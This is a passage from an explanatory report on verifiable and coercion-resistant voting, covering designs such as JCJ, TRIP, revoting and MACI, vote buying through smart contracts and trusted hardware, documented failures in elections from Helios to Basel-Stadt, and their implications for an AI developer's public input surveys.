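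Ordering people to stay away does the same damage on average as ordering them to vote at random. Twenty people who all agree with a statement add 20 to the lead of agree votes over disagree votes. If they stay away they add nothing, and if they vote at random their votes roughly cancel out. Making all 20 disagree would do twice as much harm, but the coercer would have to control what they voted for. Receipt-freeness alone does not prevent either kind of coercion, because neither requires people to prove how they voted.

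### Why verification tends to produce receipts

Ordinary encryption gives the voter a receipt. In the worked example of Helios encryption, ballot 1 was (16, 4), a yes vote with the random number 4. If the voter tells a buyer that random number, the buyer can repeat the calculation and find (16, 4) on the bulletin board. A no vote with the same random number would have been (16, 2), and no other random number would make (16, 4) a no vote, so the voter can't lie about how they voted.

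Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues, in *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, show that this problem is not specific to one form of encryption. Suppose that everything the record contains about voter i is

B = h(P, V, s, v, r),

where h is a known procedure, P is public information, V is the voter's identity, s their secret key, v their vote and r a random value they choose. Universal verifiability requires the record to determine the vote uniquely. A voter who reveals s and r therefore lets anyone run h and confirm v. It follows that no system of this form can be both universally verifiable and receipt-free.

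Chevallier-Mames and colleagues also prove that votes cannot stay secret from someone with unlimited computing power if the checking rules accept a bulletin board of any size. Suppose three encrypted ballots contain two yes votes. Someone who can break the encryption removes one ballot and counts the rest. If one yes vote remains, the missing ballot was a yes. This attack would fail if a count were valid only when every registered voter had taken part, but the researchers consider such a rule unrealistic. The published abstract of *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes* restricts the results to systems that publish a list of the people who voted and count the votes for each candidate.

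These results do not rule out systems that are both verifiable and secret in practice. Encryption that nobody can currently break satisfies most definitions of ballot secrecy. Keeler and Smyth argue that the two properties have often seemed to conflict because researchers defined them too strictly. The formula implies that for receipt-freeness, either the record must depend on something the voter doesn't control, or the voter must be able to lie about what it means. Hirt and Sako, for example, assume that the authorities can send voters messages that a buyer cannot intercept.

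Yin, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Scalable Coercion-resistant Blockchain Decision-making Scheme*, sort coercion-resistant systems by what the voter can lie about. Voters can lie about which credential is real if the system allows fake credentials, or deny having voted again if it allows re-voting. In systems based on secure hardware, a device chooses the random number used for encryption and never reveals it, so voters can lie about what the device encrypted. Such devices make coercion resistance easy, but secrecy and verifiability then both depend on the devices working as claimed.

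### Giving the coercer a fake credential

The 2005 system of Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, usually called JCJ, lets a voter obey the coercer with a credential that does not count.

When a voter registers, the election authority creates a random credential and posts an encrypted copy on the bulletin board. It sends the credential to the voter with a proof that the encrypted copy matches. The proof convinces the voter but nobody else, because the voter could have forged it. To vote, the person posts an encrypted choice, an encrypted copy of the credential, and zero-knowledge proofs that they know what both contain. A voter under coercion gives the coercer a made-up random credential and a forged proof that it matches. Once alone, the voter can use the real credential to cast the vote they want.

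After voting closes, the trustees shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credential on each one with the registered credentials. They use a test that shows whether two encryptions contain the same value without revealing it. They discard ballots with no match and decrypt the votes on the rest. Anyone can check these steps. The coercer can see that the trustees discarded some ballots but cannot tell whose, because the ballots were shuffled.

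JCJ is consistent with the result that Chevallier-Mames and colleagues proved. A voter can still prove what a particular ballot contains, but not that the ballot counted. JCJ requires a registration authority that keeps the real credential secret and a private way to deliver it to the voter. Voters must also be able to store a cryptographic secret, hide it from the people they live with and lie convincingly under pressure.

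JCJ is slow because the trustees may have to compare every ballot with every other and with every registered credential, so the work grows with the square of the number of ballots. Yin and colleagues avoid most of this work by letting voters register their fake credentials too, with an encrypted voting weight of zero. After a shuffle, the trustees can decrypt all the credentials and match them directly, since nobody can see which ones carry weight. Their prototype counted votes more than six times as fast as VoteAgain, a re-voting system, when over 10,000 people voted and more than half cast an extra ballot.

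### Making credentials in a booth

JCJ leaves open how ordinary people would receive a credential that they know is real but cannot prove is real. Merino, Colombo and colleagues (2025) offer an answer with TRIP, a registration system that prints credentials on paper. They designed it as part of a larger voting system called Votegral.

The voter shows identification at a desk, receives a ticket and enters a booth. The booth contains a kiosk and envelopes, each printed with a different random code. To make a real credential, the voter scans the ticket, and the kiosk prints a symbol and a code on a strip of receipt paper. The voter picks an envelope with the same symbol and scans it. The kiosk then prints two more codes, and the voter puts the strip inside the envelope. To make a fake credential, the voter scans an envelope first and the kiosk prints the whole strip at once. The finished credentials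 look alike, so the voter marks the envelopes in some private way to tell them apart.

The order of printing matters because the strip and envelope together record a zero-knowledge proof. The first code is the kiosk's commitment, the envelope supplies a random challenge, and the kiosk's last codes include its response. In a typical proof of this kind, anyone can check that g^t = A × y^c, where g and y are public numbers, A is the commitment, c is the challenge and t is the response. If the kiosk must print A before it reads c, it can produce a valid t only if its claim is true. If it reads c first, it can choose any t and calculate A = g^t ÷ y^c, which passes the check even if the claim is false. The voter sees the printing order, but the strip and envelope do not record it.

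Before leaving, the voter has an official scan any one of the credentials. They all carry the same tag, which contains the encrypted public key of the real credential. The voter later activates the credentials on their own or a friend's phone or computer. A coercer who demands three fake credentials and the real one will get four fakes, because the voter can always make one more. If the coercer might search the voter outside, an optional extension lets the voter delegate their vote in the booth, for instance to a political party, and leave with only fake credentials.

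Merino and colleagues timed the process without human involvement. One real and one fake credential together took 19.7 seconds of waiting on a cheap shop kiosk, the slowest of four machines, and 15.8 seconds on a laptop. Printing and scanning accounted for most of the delay. They also compared how long four systems would take to count a million votes on a server with 128 processor cores.

| System | Protection against coercion | Can outsiders verify the count? | Time to count a million votes |
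|---|---|---|---|
| Civitas, based on JCJ | Fake credentials | Yes | 1,768 years (estimated) |
| Votegral | Fake credentials | Yes | 25 hours |
| VoteAgain | Voting again | Only by trusting the authority | 19 hours |
| Swiss Post | None | Yes | 27 hours |

Counting time in Civitas grows with the square of the number of votes, so small votes take much less time to count. Scaling down the figure for Civitas, counting 1,000 votes would take around 15 hours. For a panel the size of those that Anthropic and OpenAI used, counting time is not the main obstacle to using fake credentials.

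Whether people can use the system is a more serious concern. In a study of 150 people in a north-eastern US city, 83% created a real credential and cast a mock vote with it. Participants gave TRIP a usability score of 70.4, slightly above the industry average of 68, and found it about as usable as a version without fake credentials. Still, 17% failed, and a coercion-resistant system can't warn someone who votes with the wrong credential, because the coercer would see the warning too.

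The study also tested a dishonest kiosk that issued fake credentials as real ones. Among participants with security education, 47% noticed and reported it, compared with 10% of those without. If one voter in ten would report it, the chance of cheating 50 voters without a report is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the chance for 20 voters is 12%. As with checking a ballot, the protection works best in large elections.

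Voters who are not being coerced can verify what the kiosk gives them, so they do not have to trust it. Coerced voters must trust that the registrar will not help the coercer. Merino and colleagues consider this trust unavoidable, and they also assume that the public list of eligible voters is correct.

### Voting again later

Estonia lets online voters vote again and counts only their last vote. Someone who votes while a coercer watches can therefore replace that vote after the coercer leaves. Voters do not need fake credentials or an understanding of cryptography. According to Merino and colleagues, Estonia is the only country that has deployed a coercion-resistant online voting system, and it gave up end-to-end verifiability to do so.

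A coercer can defeat revoting by forcing the voter to vote just before the deadline, or by taking the voter's identity card until voting has closed. The record must also hide whether a person voted again, because a coercer who saw a second ballot would know that the voter had replaced the first. One design, DeVoS, divides voting into rounds. A trusted party re-encrypts the last ballot of everyone who did not vote in a round, so each voter has a new-looking ballot whether or not they voted. Qiao and colleagues point out that people can still sell their votes under DeVoS, even though they can deny having voted again.

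Loki, a system published in 2024, was meant to solve the deadline problem. A trusted server adds extra ballots to each voter's record, and every ballot carries an encrypted list of the voter's earlier free votes. If a voter under coercion gives a false list, the server ignores that ballot. The server always places a copy of the last free vote at the end of the record, so a coercer who votes at the last minute gains nothing.

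Qiao and colleagues found two flaws in Loki. First, voting histories are predictable, especially early in an election, and a coercer who correctly guesses a voter's history can cast a vote that the voter cannot override. They support this with data from Estonian elections. Second, the way the server adds ballots can reveal whether a voter obeyed an order not to vote.

They then prove that no repair can keep Loki's main advantage. In a large class of systems, including all the well-known designs, last-minute coercion can be prevented only if the voter and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. Without one, a coercer who controls the voter's device and knows everything the voter could be made to reveal can do whatever the voter can, so the authorities cannot tell which of two ballots the voter wanted. Their repaired version of Loki gives voters secret credentials again. It counts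 votes faster than the JCJ family but requires more trust in the server.

### Replacing a key in secret

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI) lets voters change their votes and secretly change their credentials. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in 2019, and blockchain communities have used it to vote on how to distribute grants.

Each participant registers a public key and signs messages with the matching secret key. A message can contain a vote or an instruction to replace the key. Participants encrypt their messages so that only a coordinator can read them, and post them on a blockchain. After voting closes, the coordinator decrypts the messages, ignores votes signed with a key that was no longer valid, and publishes the result. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the coordinator processed every message according to the rules.

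In MACI, a seller can show a buyer a signed vote, but the buyer does not know whether the seller had already replaced the signing key. This protection works only if the participant had sole control of the key for long enough to replace it. A buyer who gets the key first can replace it and lock the participant out. MACI also depends on the coordinator keeping votes secret, because the coordinator can read every vote and tell a buyer which ones counted.

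If an AI company acted as coordinator for its own public input process, it would still see individual answers, but it could no longer change or drop posted messages without detection.

### Smart contracts, trusted hardware and Dark DAOs

Most of these defences assume that a voter can secretly break a promise to the buyer. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Hacking Distributed, 2018), a blog post, argues that new technology can prevent this. Vote buying usually works badly because it is a crime, a secret ballot lets the seller cheat the buyer, and the buyer may not pay. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can hold the buyer's money and release it automatically when the seller votes as agreed. Blockchain users can also use pseudonyms and live in countries where the law does not reach them.

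Trusted hardware lets a vote buyer make sure that the seller votes as agreed. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and other people can verify which program it is running. A seller who keeps their voting key inside it can prove that the key will sign only the vote the buyer has paid for. Neither side has to trust the other, and the seller needs no receipt because they can no longer vote any other way.

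A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that decides by voting on a blockchain, often giving more votes to members who hold more of its currency. The blog post calls a secret cartel that buys these votes a Dark DAO. Trusted hardware could hide how many people had joined the cartel and how much money was available, possibly even from its founder. The post concludes that every blockchain vote is vulnerable to this kind of vote buying if people create their own keys outside a trusted environment, even if those keys are linked to verified identities.

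In 2018 this was partly speculative, and the post said Intel was unlikely to license its hardware for the purpose. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) presented a prototype but judged the short-term threat to be limited. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) described a working Dark DAO and a general-purpose wallet that can rent out, share or divide the use of a key without leaving direct traces on the blockchain. The wallet runs on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain built on trusted hardware, so its users do not need special equipment of their own.

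The DAOs may not want to stop vote buying. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) report that wealthy minorities accumulate voting power in these communities, where vote buying is legal and members have incentives to sell their votes. Some traders run bribery markets openly.

Finogina and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary voting systems. In their model, the coercer gives instructions in advance, is absent during voting and examines the evidence afterwards. One of their examples is the Benaloh challenge, which Helios uses and in which a voter decides whether to test a ballot or cast it. The voter never learns the random number behind the ballot they cast, so researchers generally believed that Helios was receipt-free as long as its software did not leak that number. But a coercer can tell the voter to let a public source of randomness decide which ballots to test, and the voter then does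 not know when it is safe to substitute their own choice. In the simplest case, a disobedient voter has a one in two chance of getting caught. A vote seller can use the same method to produce evidence for a buyer, so Helios is not receipt-free even if its software does not leak the number.

This attack and others like it worked on several systems whose designers had claimed or proved that they were receipt-free or coercion-resistant. The proofs assumed a coercer without these tools, so they may still be correct. Finogina and colleagues propose definitions in which both the coercer and the voter can use a public clock, a permanent public record, messages that open only after a set time, and tamper-proof devices. The coercer gives instructions and later receives the ballot and whatever the voter hands over. A system is coercion-resistant while votes are being cast if one published strategy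 for evading coercion works against every coercer, meaning that no coercer can tell whether the voter obeyed noticeably better than by guessing. The same strategy has to work against all of them because voters would otherwise have to work out which coercer they were facing.

The new definition of receipt-freeness similarly requires that, for every method a voter might use to produce a receipt, there is a way to fake the same evidence while voting for someone else. Finogina and colleagues prove that, once people can post time-stamped messages, this definition is equivalent to a limited form of coercion resistance. A seller can publish their own instructions before voting and is then in the same position as someone under orders.

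They also expect, but have not yet proved, that some protections are impossible in their model. If a coercer can communicate with the voter during voting, no system can both resist coercion and let voters check that their device encrypted the right choice. The coercer could run that check through the voter. If the voter had a way to fool the coercer, a corrupt device could use the same trick to fool the voter. A tamper-proof device could take the coercer's place, so no system would be safe from a coercer who supplied one.

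Their model leaves out systems in which the voter shares a secret with the authority. Its pessimistic conclusions are therefore compatible with JCJ and TRIP, and they fit Qiao and colleagues' finding that last-minute coercion is unavoidable without such secrets. Trusted hardware is most dangerous when people create their own keys, since a buyer can require them to do so inside the buyer's program. In TRIP, the voter gets the real credential in a booth where the buyer cannot see it being made, so the voter can sell a fake one instead. This protection disappears if the voter can bring a recording device into the booth, so registrars might have to ask people to leave their phones outside.

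*Liquefaction* describes another defence, a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a person knows a key and can use it without restriction. The organiser of an online vote could require this proof from every participant. Buyers would then be unable to use hardware to enforce the sale of a vote, though a participant could still choose to vote as a buyer asked.

### Buying answers from a survey panel

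Small groups are attractive targets for vote buyers. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues give the example of company boards, where a shareholder with 40% of the votes may need to buy only another 10%, while buying enough votes in a national election would be hard to hide. Public input panels are similarly vulnerable because a few dozen votes can decide whether a statement passes.

The published data from Collective Constitutional AI could also have helped a vote buyer. Each person's answers appear together under a random identifier, which protected participants from curious strangers. But each set of answers is long and probably unique, so a buyer who had told a seller how to answer some of the questions could have recognised the seller's entry.

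The buyer would first have needed to find participants, and an outsider could not easily have identified many of them because PureSpectrum recruited them privately. An open vote lacks this protection because the buyer can advertise to everyone. Some proposals for sample polls add decoy ballots that people can request and sell, which makes it harder for a buyer to know whether a purchased ballot counts.

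Fake credentials made in a booth would be expensive for a single survey and impractical for one that covers 19 countries, as OpenAI's did. They make more sense for a standing panel whose members register once and take part many times. Letting participants change their answers until the deadline would be much easier to add to an online survey, but it would help only if the organiser hid who had changed their answers and the people most at risk had a private moment before the deadline. Neither method is easy to apply to written comments, because an author can tell a buyer in advance exactly what they will write.

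All of these defences work only for people who want their own vote to count. A voter under threat has good reason to use a fake credential or vote again, and a seller with strong political views may enjoy cheating the buyer. A survey participant who came only for the fee may take a buyer's money too and vote as asked, or rent out their place on the panel. A promise is worth less to a buyer who cannot check it, but the participants who keep their promises still change the result.

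## Failures of verifiable voting in real elections

Universities, associations, cities and national governments have used verifiable or partly verifiable systems in binding elections since the late 2000s, and some of those elections have gone wrong. The causes were lost keys, faulty proofs, home-made encryption, software that differed from its design, overloaded servers, and voters who never checked their votes. As far as anyone knows, no attacker broke sound encryption in any of these elections.

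### Lost keys

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main learned society of academic cryptographers, elects its officers with Helios. Its members voted from 17 October to 16 November 2025 to fill seven posts. Three members of the election committee were trustees, and the count required all three of their keys, but one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his. The association told members that it could neither obtain nor verify the result, and called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Gutmann (2025) forwarded the announcement to a cryptography mailing list in *When your security is too secure*.

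Outsiders could see the cause because the public election page showed which trustees had submitted their part of the decryption. The IACR cancelled the vote and, as DIGIT reported, reran it from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and list of voters. According to heise online's *WTF*, Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association adopted a fixed procedure for handling keys. Both *WTF* and Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported that any two of the three keys are now enough for decryption.

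The IACR had required all three keys so that no two trustees could read votes together, but now any two can. Suppose, for illustration, that each trustee has a 2% chance of losing their key and a 2% chance of being willing to conspire, independently of the others.

| Keys needed | Chance that lost keys stop the count | Chance that enough trustees conspire to read votes |
|---|---|---|
| All three of three | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
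| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Requiring two of three trustees instead of all three makes a failed count about 50 times less likely but a successful conspiracy about 150 times more likely. Requiring three of five would make both less likely than requiring two of three, but the association would have to find two additional reliable trustees.

In 2024 Benaloh and colleagues described a simple remedy for three trustees sitting at a table, in which each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so any two of them together hold all three keys. Louvain kept backup copies on several USB sticks. More formal threshold protocols can also go wrong. Benaloh and colleagues found that a paper cited by Belenios, a voting system related to Helios, defines a protocol that is insecure when most of the trustees are dishonest. Belenios avoided the problem only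 because it requires an additional proof that the paper does not.

The figures in the table also assume that keys fail separately. In March 2026, three failed together in Basel-Stadt, a Swiss canton that lets citizens abroad and people with disabilities vote online through a Swiss Post system. On 5 March, three days before a national referendum, the canton warned the Federal Chancellery that it might not be able to decrypt the online votes. Officials tried three USB sticks with the correct code, but none worked. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reported that 2,048 votes went uncounted.

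The 2,000 uncounted votes in Basel made up less than 4% of the canton's votes, and the margins were wide enough that the national results stood. Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician living in Alsace, protested outside the city hall and complained that the canton had told voters about the problem too late for them to vote another way. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* also reported that prosecutors had opened an investigation on an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. The canton had planned to extend online voting to residents in 2026, but suspended it until the end of that year.

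Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), a post by a security researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the Swiss Post system, uses the public code to work out what the sticks probably contained. The software derives the electoral board's secret key from its members' passwords, then deletes the passwords and needs them again only for the count, which would explain why voting worked normally. The researcher finds it hard to believe that three secure sticks failed at once by chance, and suspects that someone with physical access made them erase themselves. This suspicion is conjecture, because the public code can show which key is missing but not whether someone destroyed it on purpose.

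The canton insists that the incident had nothing to do with the Swiss Post system. Michael Hermann, a Swiss political scientist, disagrees, arguing that a system should be secure enough to rule out human error. No system can meet that standard, but he has a point, because the Swiss design requires keys from both Swiss Post and the canton. The encrypted votes were intact, but the canton's key was also part of the system.

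### Proofs that did not prove

A faulty proof is more dangerous than a lost key because it can go unnoticed. Observers can see every check pass and accept a false result. *Privacy and Verifiability in Voting Systems* (Jonker, Mauw and Pang, 2013) observed that researchers did not often test other people's claims about voting systems. When they did, the claims failed often enough to justify caution.

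Helios had a flaw in how it calculated the challenge for a proof. In *How not to prove yourself* (2012), David Bernhard, Olivier Pereira and Bogdan Warinschi showed that it hashed the prover's opening commitments but left out the statement that the proof was supposed to establish. A dishonest prover could therefore learn the challenge first and then choose parts of the statement to fit it. In some types of election, dishonest participants could have changed the result or kept the count from finishing. The fix was to include the whole statement in the hash.

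A year earlier, Véronique Cortier and Ben Smyth had found a weakness in Helios's ballot secrecy. A voter could submit a copy of another person's encrypted ballot without knowing what it contained. In an election with three voters, the copied choice has at least two votes, so the published total reveals how the other person voted. In a large electorate, one extra vote reveals almost nothing. Cortier and Smyth proposed that Helios reject ballots that repeat material from earlier ones.

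Both kinds of weakness were publicly known when Swiss Post invited outsiders to examine a new voting system in early 2019. The Spanish company Scytl had written the system, which Swiss Post intended to be the first in Switzerland to let observers verify the entire count. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague studied the code and in March found that its proof of correct shuffling did not work. Other researchers independently found the same flaw.

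The shuffle proof used commitments, which let the server fix a value without revealing it until later. A typical commitment to a value m has the form g^m × h^r, where r is random and g and h are public numbers. It prevents the server from changing the value only if nobody knows which power of g equals h. In Scytl's code, the authority running the shuffle could generate g and h itself without having to show how. An authority that knew the relationship between them could have opened a commitment to a different value, replaced votes during the shuffle, and published a proof that passed verification.

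The researchers then found that the system's proof of correct decryption left part of the statement out of the hash, a mistake similar to one in Helios that Pereira had helped describe seven years earlier. A dishonest authority could have turned chosen valid votes into nonsense, which the count would have discarded, and still produced a proof that passed verification. The three researchers and Thomas Haines published the full analysis in 2020 as *How not to prove your election outcome*.

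A related error affected the codes that let voters check their own choices, and it was present in a version of the system that four cantons, including Basel-Stadt, were already using. Swiss Post withheld that version from the May 2019 vote and gave up the system that summer. No evidence emerged that anyone had exploited the flaws. According to the Regierungsrat des Kantons Basel-Stadt, the canton's government, online voting there stopped in 2019 and resumed in June 2023, after Swiss Post had developed a replacement.

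The Australian state of New South Wales was using a Scytl system called iVote for a state election that same month, and its electoral commission confirmed that iVote also had the shuffle flaw found in the Swiss system. Few people outside the commission would have known about the flaw if Swiss Post had kept its code private.

### Home-made encryption in Moscow

In September 2019, Moscow let residents of a few districts vote online for the city parliament. The city had published parts of the code that summer and invited people to attack it. Pierrick Gaudry, a French researcher, found that the system encrypted each vote three times with ElGamal, using primes shorter than 256 bits. The university election at Louvain had used 2,048-bit primes ten years earlier.

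Encrypting three times did little to make up for the short keys. An attacker can break each layer in the same way, so three layers take only about three times as much work as one, while longer keys make every layer far harder to break. Gaudry could recover the keys in about 20 minutes with an ordinary computer and free software. Voting lasted a day, so an attacker could have read most of the votes as they came in. The flaw mainly threatened secrecy, since being able to read a vote does not by itself let anyone change it.

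The city switched to a single layer with a 1,024-digit prime. Alexander Golovnev then found that the new version still leaked some information about each vote, and the city changed it again shortly before the election. Gaudry and Golovnev describe both attacks in *Breaking the encryption scheme of the Moscow Internet voting system* (2020). Both weaknesses came from designing a new encryption scheme when well-tested ones were freely available. The city had only a few weeks to test the replacement.

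### A French system that differed from its design

French citizens abroad cast more than 500,000 online votes in the legislative election of June 2022. The system was supposed to be verifiable. After voting, each person received a reference for checking that their ballot was in the electronic ballot box, and outside researchers checked the count.

Alexandre Debant and Lucca Hirschi had no complete public specification of the system when they wrote *Reversing, Breaking, and Fixing the French Legislative Election E-Voting Protocol* (2023), so they reconstructed the protocol from French legal requirements and the code that the voting website sent to browsers. The reference that voters used to check their ballots was supposed to be a fingerprint of the encrypted ballot, but the software did not ensure that the reference on the screen belonged to the ballot the browser had sent. Someone in control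 of the voting server could therefore have discarded a ballot and given the voter a reference that still passed the check. Debant and Hirschi found six variants of their attacks, some of which could reveal how people had voted.

The outside check of the count could not have detected the missing ballots, because it covered only ballots that reached the ballot box. The organisers accepted the findings and adopted most of the fixes for later elections. Debant and Hirschi did not report that anyone used the attacks in 2022, but voters in that election relied on a check that could mislead them.

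### Outages and court-ordered reruns

On 4 December 2021, New South Wales held local elections and allowed far more people than before to vote through iVote. The system could not handle the demand, and some people entitled to use it could not vote. The electoral commission compared the number of people affected with the margin in each contest and concluded that the outage could have changed who won seats in Kempsey, Singleton and one ward of Shellharbour. At the commissioner's request, the state's Supreme Court voided those three results in March 2022, and voters voted again in July. The commission did not use iVote at the next state election.

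France had similar problems in 2022, separate from the flaws that Debant and Hirschi found. Some citizens abroad never received the codes they needed to vote online. In January 2023 the Constitutional Council annulled the results for two seats because of faults in the internet vote, and France had to rerun both elections.

Cryptographic checks do not address failures that prevent people from voting. A bulletin board can show that nobody removed a ballot, but not that someone was unable to log in and cast one. In New South Wales, detecting the damage required records of who had applied to vote online, and repairing it required a court with the power to order new elections.

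### Voters who do not check

Louvain, where about 30% of voters checked, had by far the highest rate of any measured election. Takoma Park, Maryland, held a binding election in 2009 with Scantegrity II, a verifiable paper system, and about 80 of the 1,728 voters checked their confirmation codes online. Estonian voters can use a phone app to check their online vote for a short time after casting it. *Log Analysis of Estonian Internet Voting 2013–2014* (Sven Heiberg, Arnis Parsovs and Jan Willemson, 2015) found that 3.4% did so in 2013 and 4.0% in 2014. In New South Wales, voters could phone a service that read their vote back to them, and 1.7% used it in 2015, according to the electoral commission.

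Applied to these rates, the detection formula gives the chance that at least one person would notice 20 altered votes.

| Election | Share of voters who checked | Chance that someone notices 20 altered votes |
|---|---|---|
| Louvain, 2009 | About 30% | Over 99.9% |
| Takoma Park, 2009 | About 5% | 64% |
| Estonia, 2014 | 4.0% | 56% |
| Estonia, 2013 | 3.4% | 50% |
| New South Wales, 2015 | 1.7% | 29% |

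The low rates may have been enough in Estonia and New South Wales, where hundreds of thousands of people voted online, but they would not be enough in a group of 1,000.

The formula also counts every voter who looks at the printed ballot as someone who would notice an error and report it. Matthew Bernhard and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, using a mock polling place where 241 people voted on machines that printed a paper ballot with one of their choices changed. Only 40% looked over the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. People caught the change much more often when they had a written list of their choices and a poll worker reminded them to compare it with the printout.

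Some people have trouble casting a vote at all. Claudia Acemyan and colleagues (2014) asked 37 people to vote with Helios, Scantegrity II and another verifiable paper system, Prêt à Voter. Only 58% of the attempts produced a cast ballot. At that rate, confusion would be a bigger problem for an organiser than fraud, though the study was small and people were using unfamiliar systems without much help.

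### Decidim and the cost of keeping a system running

Low use and high complexity also make verifiable voting hard to sustain. Decidim, an open-source platform started in Barcelona that many cities use for public consultations, added an elections module around 2021. The module encrypted votes in the browser, split the key among trustees and posted the ballots on a separate bulletin board. Decidim's developers later removed the module.

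A city that used the module had to recruit trustees, run the bulletin board as an additional service and keep both working as the rest of the platform changed. Most consultations do not decide who holds office, so an ordinary login and a button are enough. Governments that treat online voting as part of their elections spend much more. The Regierungsrat reports that Basel-Stadt's parliament set aside 5.9 million Swiss francs for trials from 2017 to 2026. The canton could not offer online voting for about four of those years.

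### Is a failure that everyone can see a success?

Supporters of verifiable voting can point out that researchers found several of the flaws because organisers had published their code and proofs, and that secret systems may have just as many undiscovered flaws. They can also argue that an election with no result is better than one with a false result. After the Basel failure, the Federal Chancellery told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the incident did not call the trials into question but underlined the need for them.

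Current Swiss practice gives the argument some support. The Regierungsrat describes a system that is open to continuous public testing, with public source code and documentation that let experts run it themselves. Reversemode reports that Swiss Post has fixed the serious flaw the researcher found in 2022, which could have let a malicious USB stick take over a computer. Swiss Post's latest test found no critical flaws and one high-risk issue, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

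The argument fits some of the failures much better than others.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Could a false result have passed the checks? |
|---|---|---|
| Helios, 2011–2012 | Researchers studying the public design | Yes, in some types of election |
| Swiss Post and Scytl, 2019 | Researchers reading the published code | Yes, if insiders had exploited the flaws |
| Moscow, 2019 | Researchers reading the published code | Not through the weak encryption alone |
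| New South Wales, 2021 | Voters who could not get in | The count could be correct and the wrong person still win |
| France, 2022 | Researchers reconstructing the protocol | Yes, if whoever controlled the server had cheated |
| IACR, 2025 | The failed count | No |
| Basel-Stadt, 2026 | The failed preparation for the count | No |

Switzerland in 2019 provides the best evidence for openness. Outsiders found the flaws in the new system before any canton used it, although the flawed voter codes had already been in use. Their work also exposed a fault in another country's system. Moscow benefited from publishing its code too, but published it too late for the repairs to be tested properly. Debant and Hirschi's work on the French system is also evidence for openness, although the organisers had not published enough for outsiders to examine the system fully and the public learned of the flaws only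 after the election.

Publishing code also doesn't help unless qualified people read it. The hashing mistake in Helios had been in the scientific literature for seven years, yet Scytl still made a similar one in a national system. Lewis, Pereira, Teague and Haines examined the Swiss code because Switzerland was about to use the software for national votes. A club, or a company running a survey, can publish just as much code without any expert reading it.

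Whether having no result is better than having a false one depends on what happens next. The IACR could start again within days, with the same candidates and voters, so it mainly lost time. Basel-Stadt did not repeat its vote, and 2,048 people had no say. In New South Wales, a rerun was possible only because a court could order it. When a rerun is held months later, people also know how the first election went, and some of them will not take part again.

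Requiring every key also lets any one trustee cancel the election, a risk the defenders' argument leaves out. If the other trustees have already published their parts of the decryption, the last trustee can work out the total before deciding whether to contribute. There is no reason to think this happened at the IACR. But a trustee who disliked the result could claim to have lost a key, and in Basel even a criminal investigation did not quickly settle whether the failure was an accident.

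### The same failures in an AI developer's survey

An annual process run by an AI company with 1,000 participants would probably not suffer all of these failures. Weak encryption is the easiest to avoid, because the company can use an established method. Faulty proofs are also unlikely if it uses a mature system without changing it. However, the company may want changes, since Helios does not handle statements that participants write themselves. New proofs written for a single survey would get less scrutiny than Scytl's did. Small groups are more exposed to weaknesses like the copied ballots in Helios, particularly if the organiser publishes separate totals for each country or opinion group.

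Lost keys are much more likely to recur, because the trustees would be volunteers who use their keys once and then have no reason to think about them for months. Copying the keys to guard against loss can also undo the protection that separate trustees provide. Benaloh and colleagues explain that when a trustee loses a key, people tend to blame the organiser and the technology supplier, so both have a strong incentive to arrange for copies of every key. They describe a 2022 trial in Franklin County, Idaho, where voters cast 113 ballots and ordinary citizens acted as trustees on devices with the software already installed. The election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with backup copies of the keys on USB drives.

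The Idaho arrangement allowed votes to be counted even if a trustee forgot a key, but it did little to stop an administrator from reading them early. An AI company that kept backup keys itself could also read its survey's answers early. Benaloh and colleagues suggest replacing human trustees with several secure hardware devices that publish a signed record of everything they decrypt. This would make unauthorised decryption visible, but people would have to trust the devices' manufacturers and the company staff who operate them.

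The company would also lose less from a failed count than an election authority does. The IACR had to vote again because it had seven posts to fill, but a developer that cannot decrypt its survey can still publish its model specification on schedule without the public's answers. If one of its employees holds a key required for the count, the company can end the process whenever the answers look inconvenient and call it an accident. Requiring any three of five keys, with at least three held by trustees independent of the company, would remove that power. The independent trustees could then produce the result without the company, and the company's two trustees could not decrypt anything alone.

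A gap between design and deployment, like the one in France, is almost certain to appear if nobody checks for it. Survey companies change their pages often, adapt them to different phones and languages, and add their own software for tracking participants and payments. An audit of the code before the survey opens does not show what each participant's browser received. Debant and Hirschi could examine the French website because it sent its code to every voter. Outsiders could examine a survey's code in the same way if the organiser gave them access, but most paid panels admit only people with a personal invitation.

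Outages would rarely ruin a survey, because the organiser can extend the deadline, but they could still distort the results. OpenAI's study covered 19 countries. If login codes failed to arrive in one of them, a particular group of people would be excluded, much as happened with undelivered codes in the French election. A survey has no winning margin to compare with the number of people shut out, and no court will order a rerun. Participants who could not log in might show up in the published data only as a slightly lower response rate.

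Low rates of checking would do the most damage in such a small group. Participants would also find it harder than voters do to notice a changed answer. A voter usually knows before election day which candidate they prefer, and the people in Bernhard's study did best when they had a written list to compare against. Someone who has answered 40 unfamiliar statements about chatbots has no such list and may not remember a week later whether they agreed with a particular one. A copy of their answers would help, but they could also use it to prove to a vote buyer how they answered.

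## Fake, duplicate and rented participants

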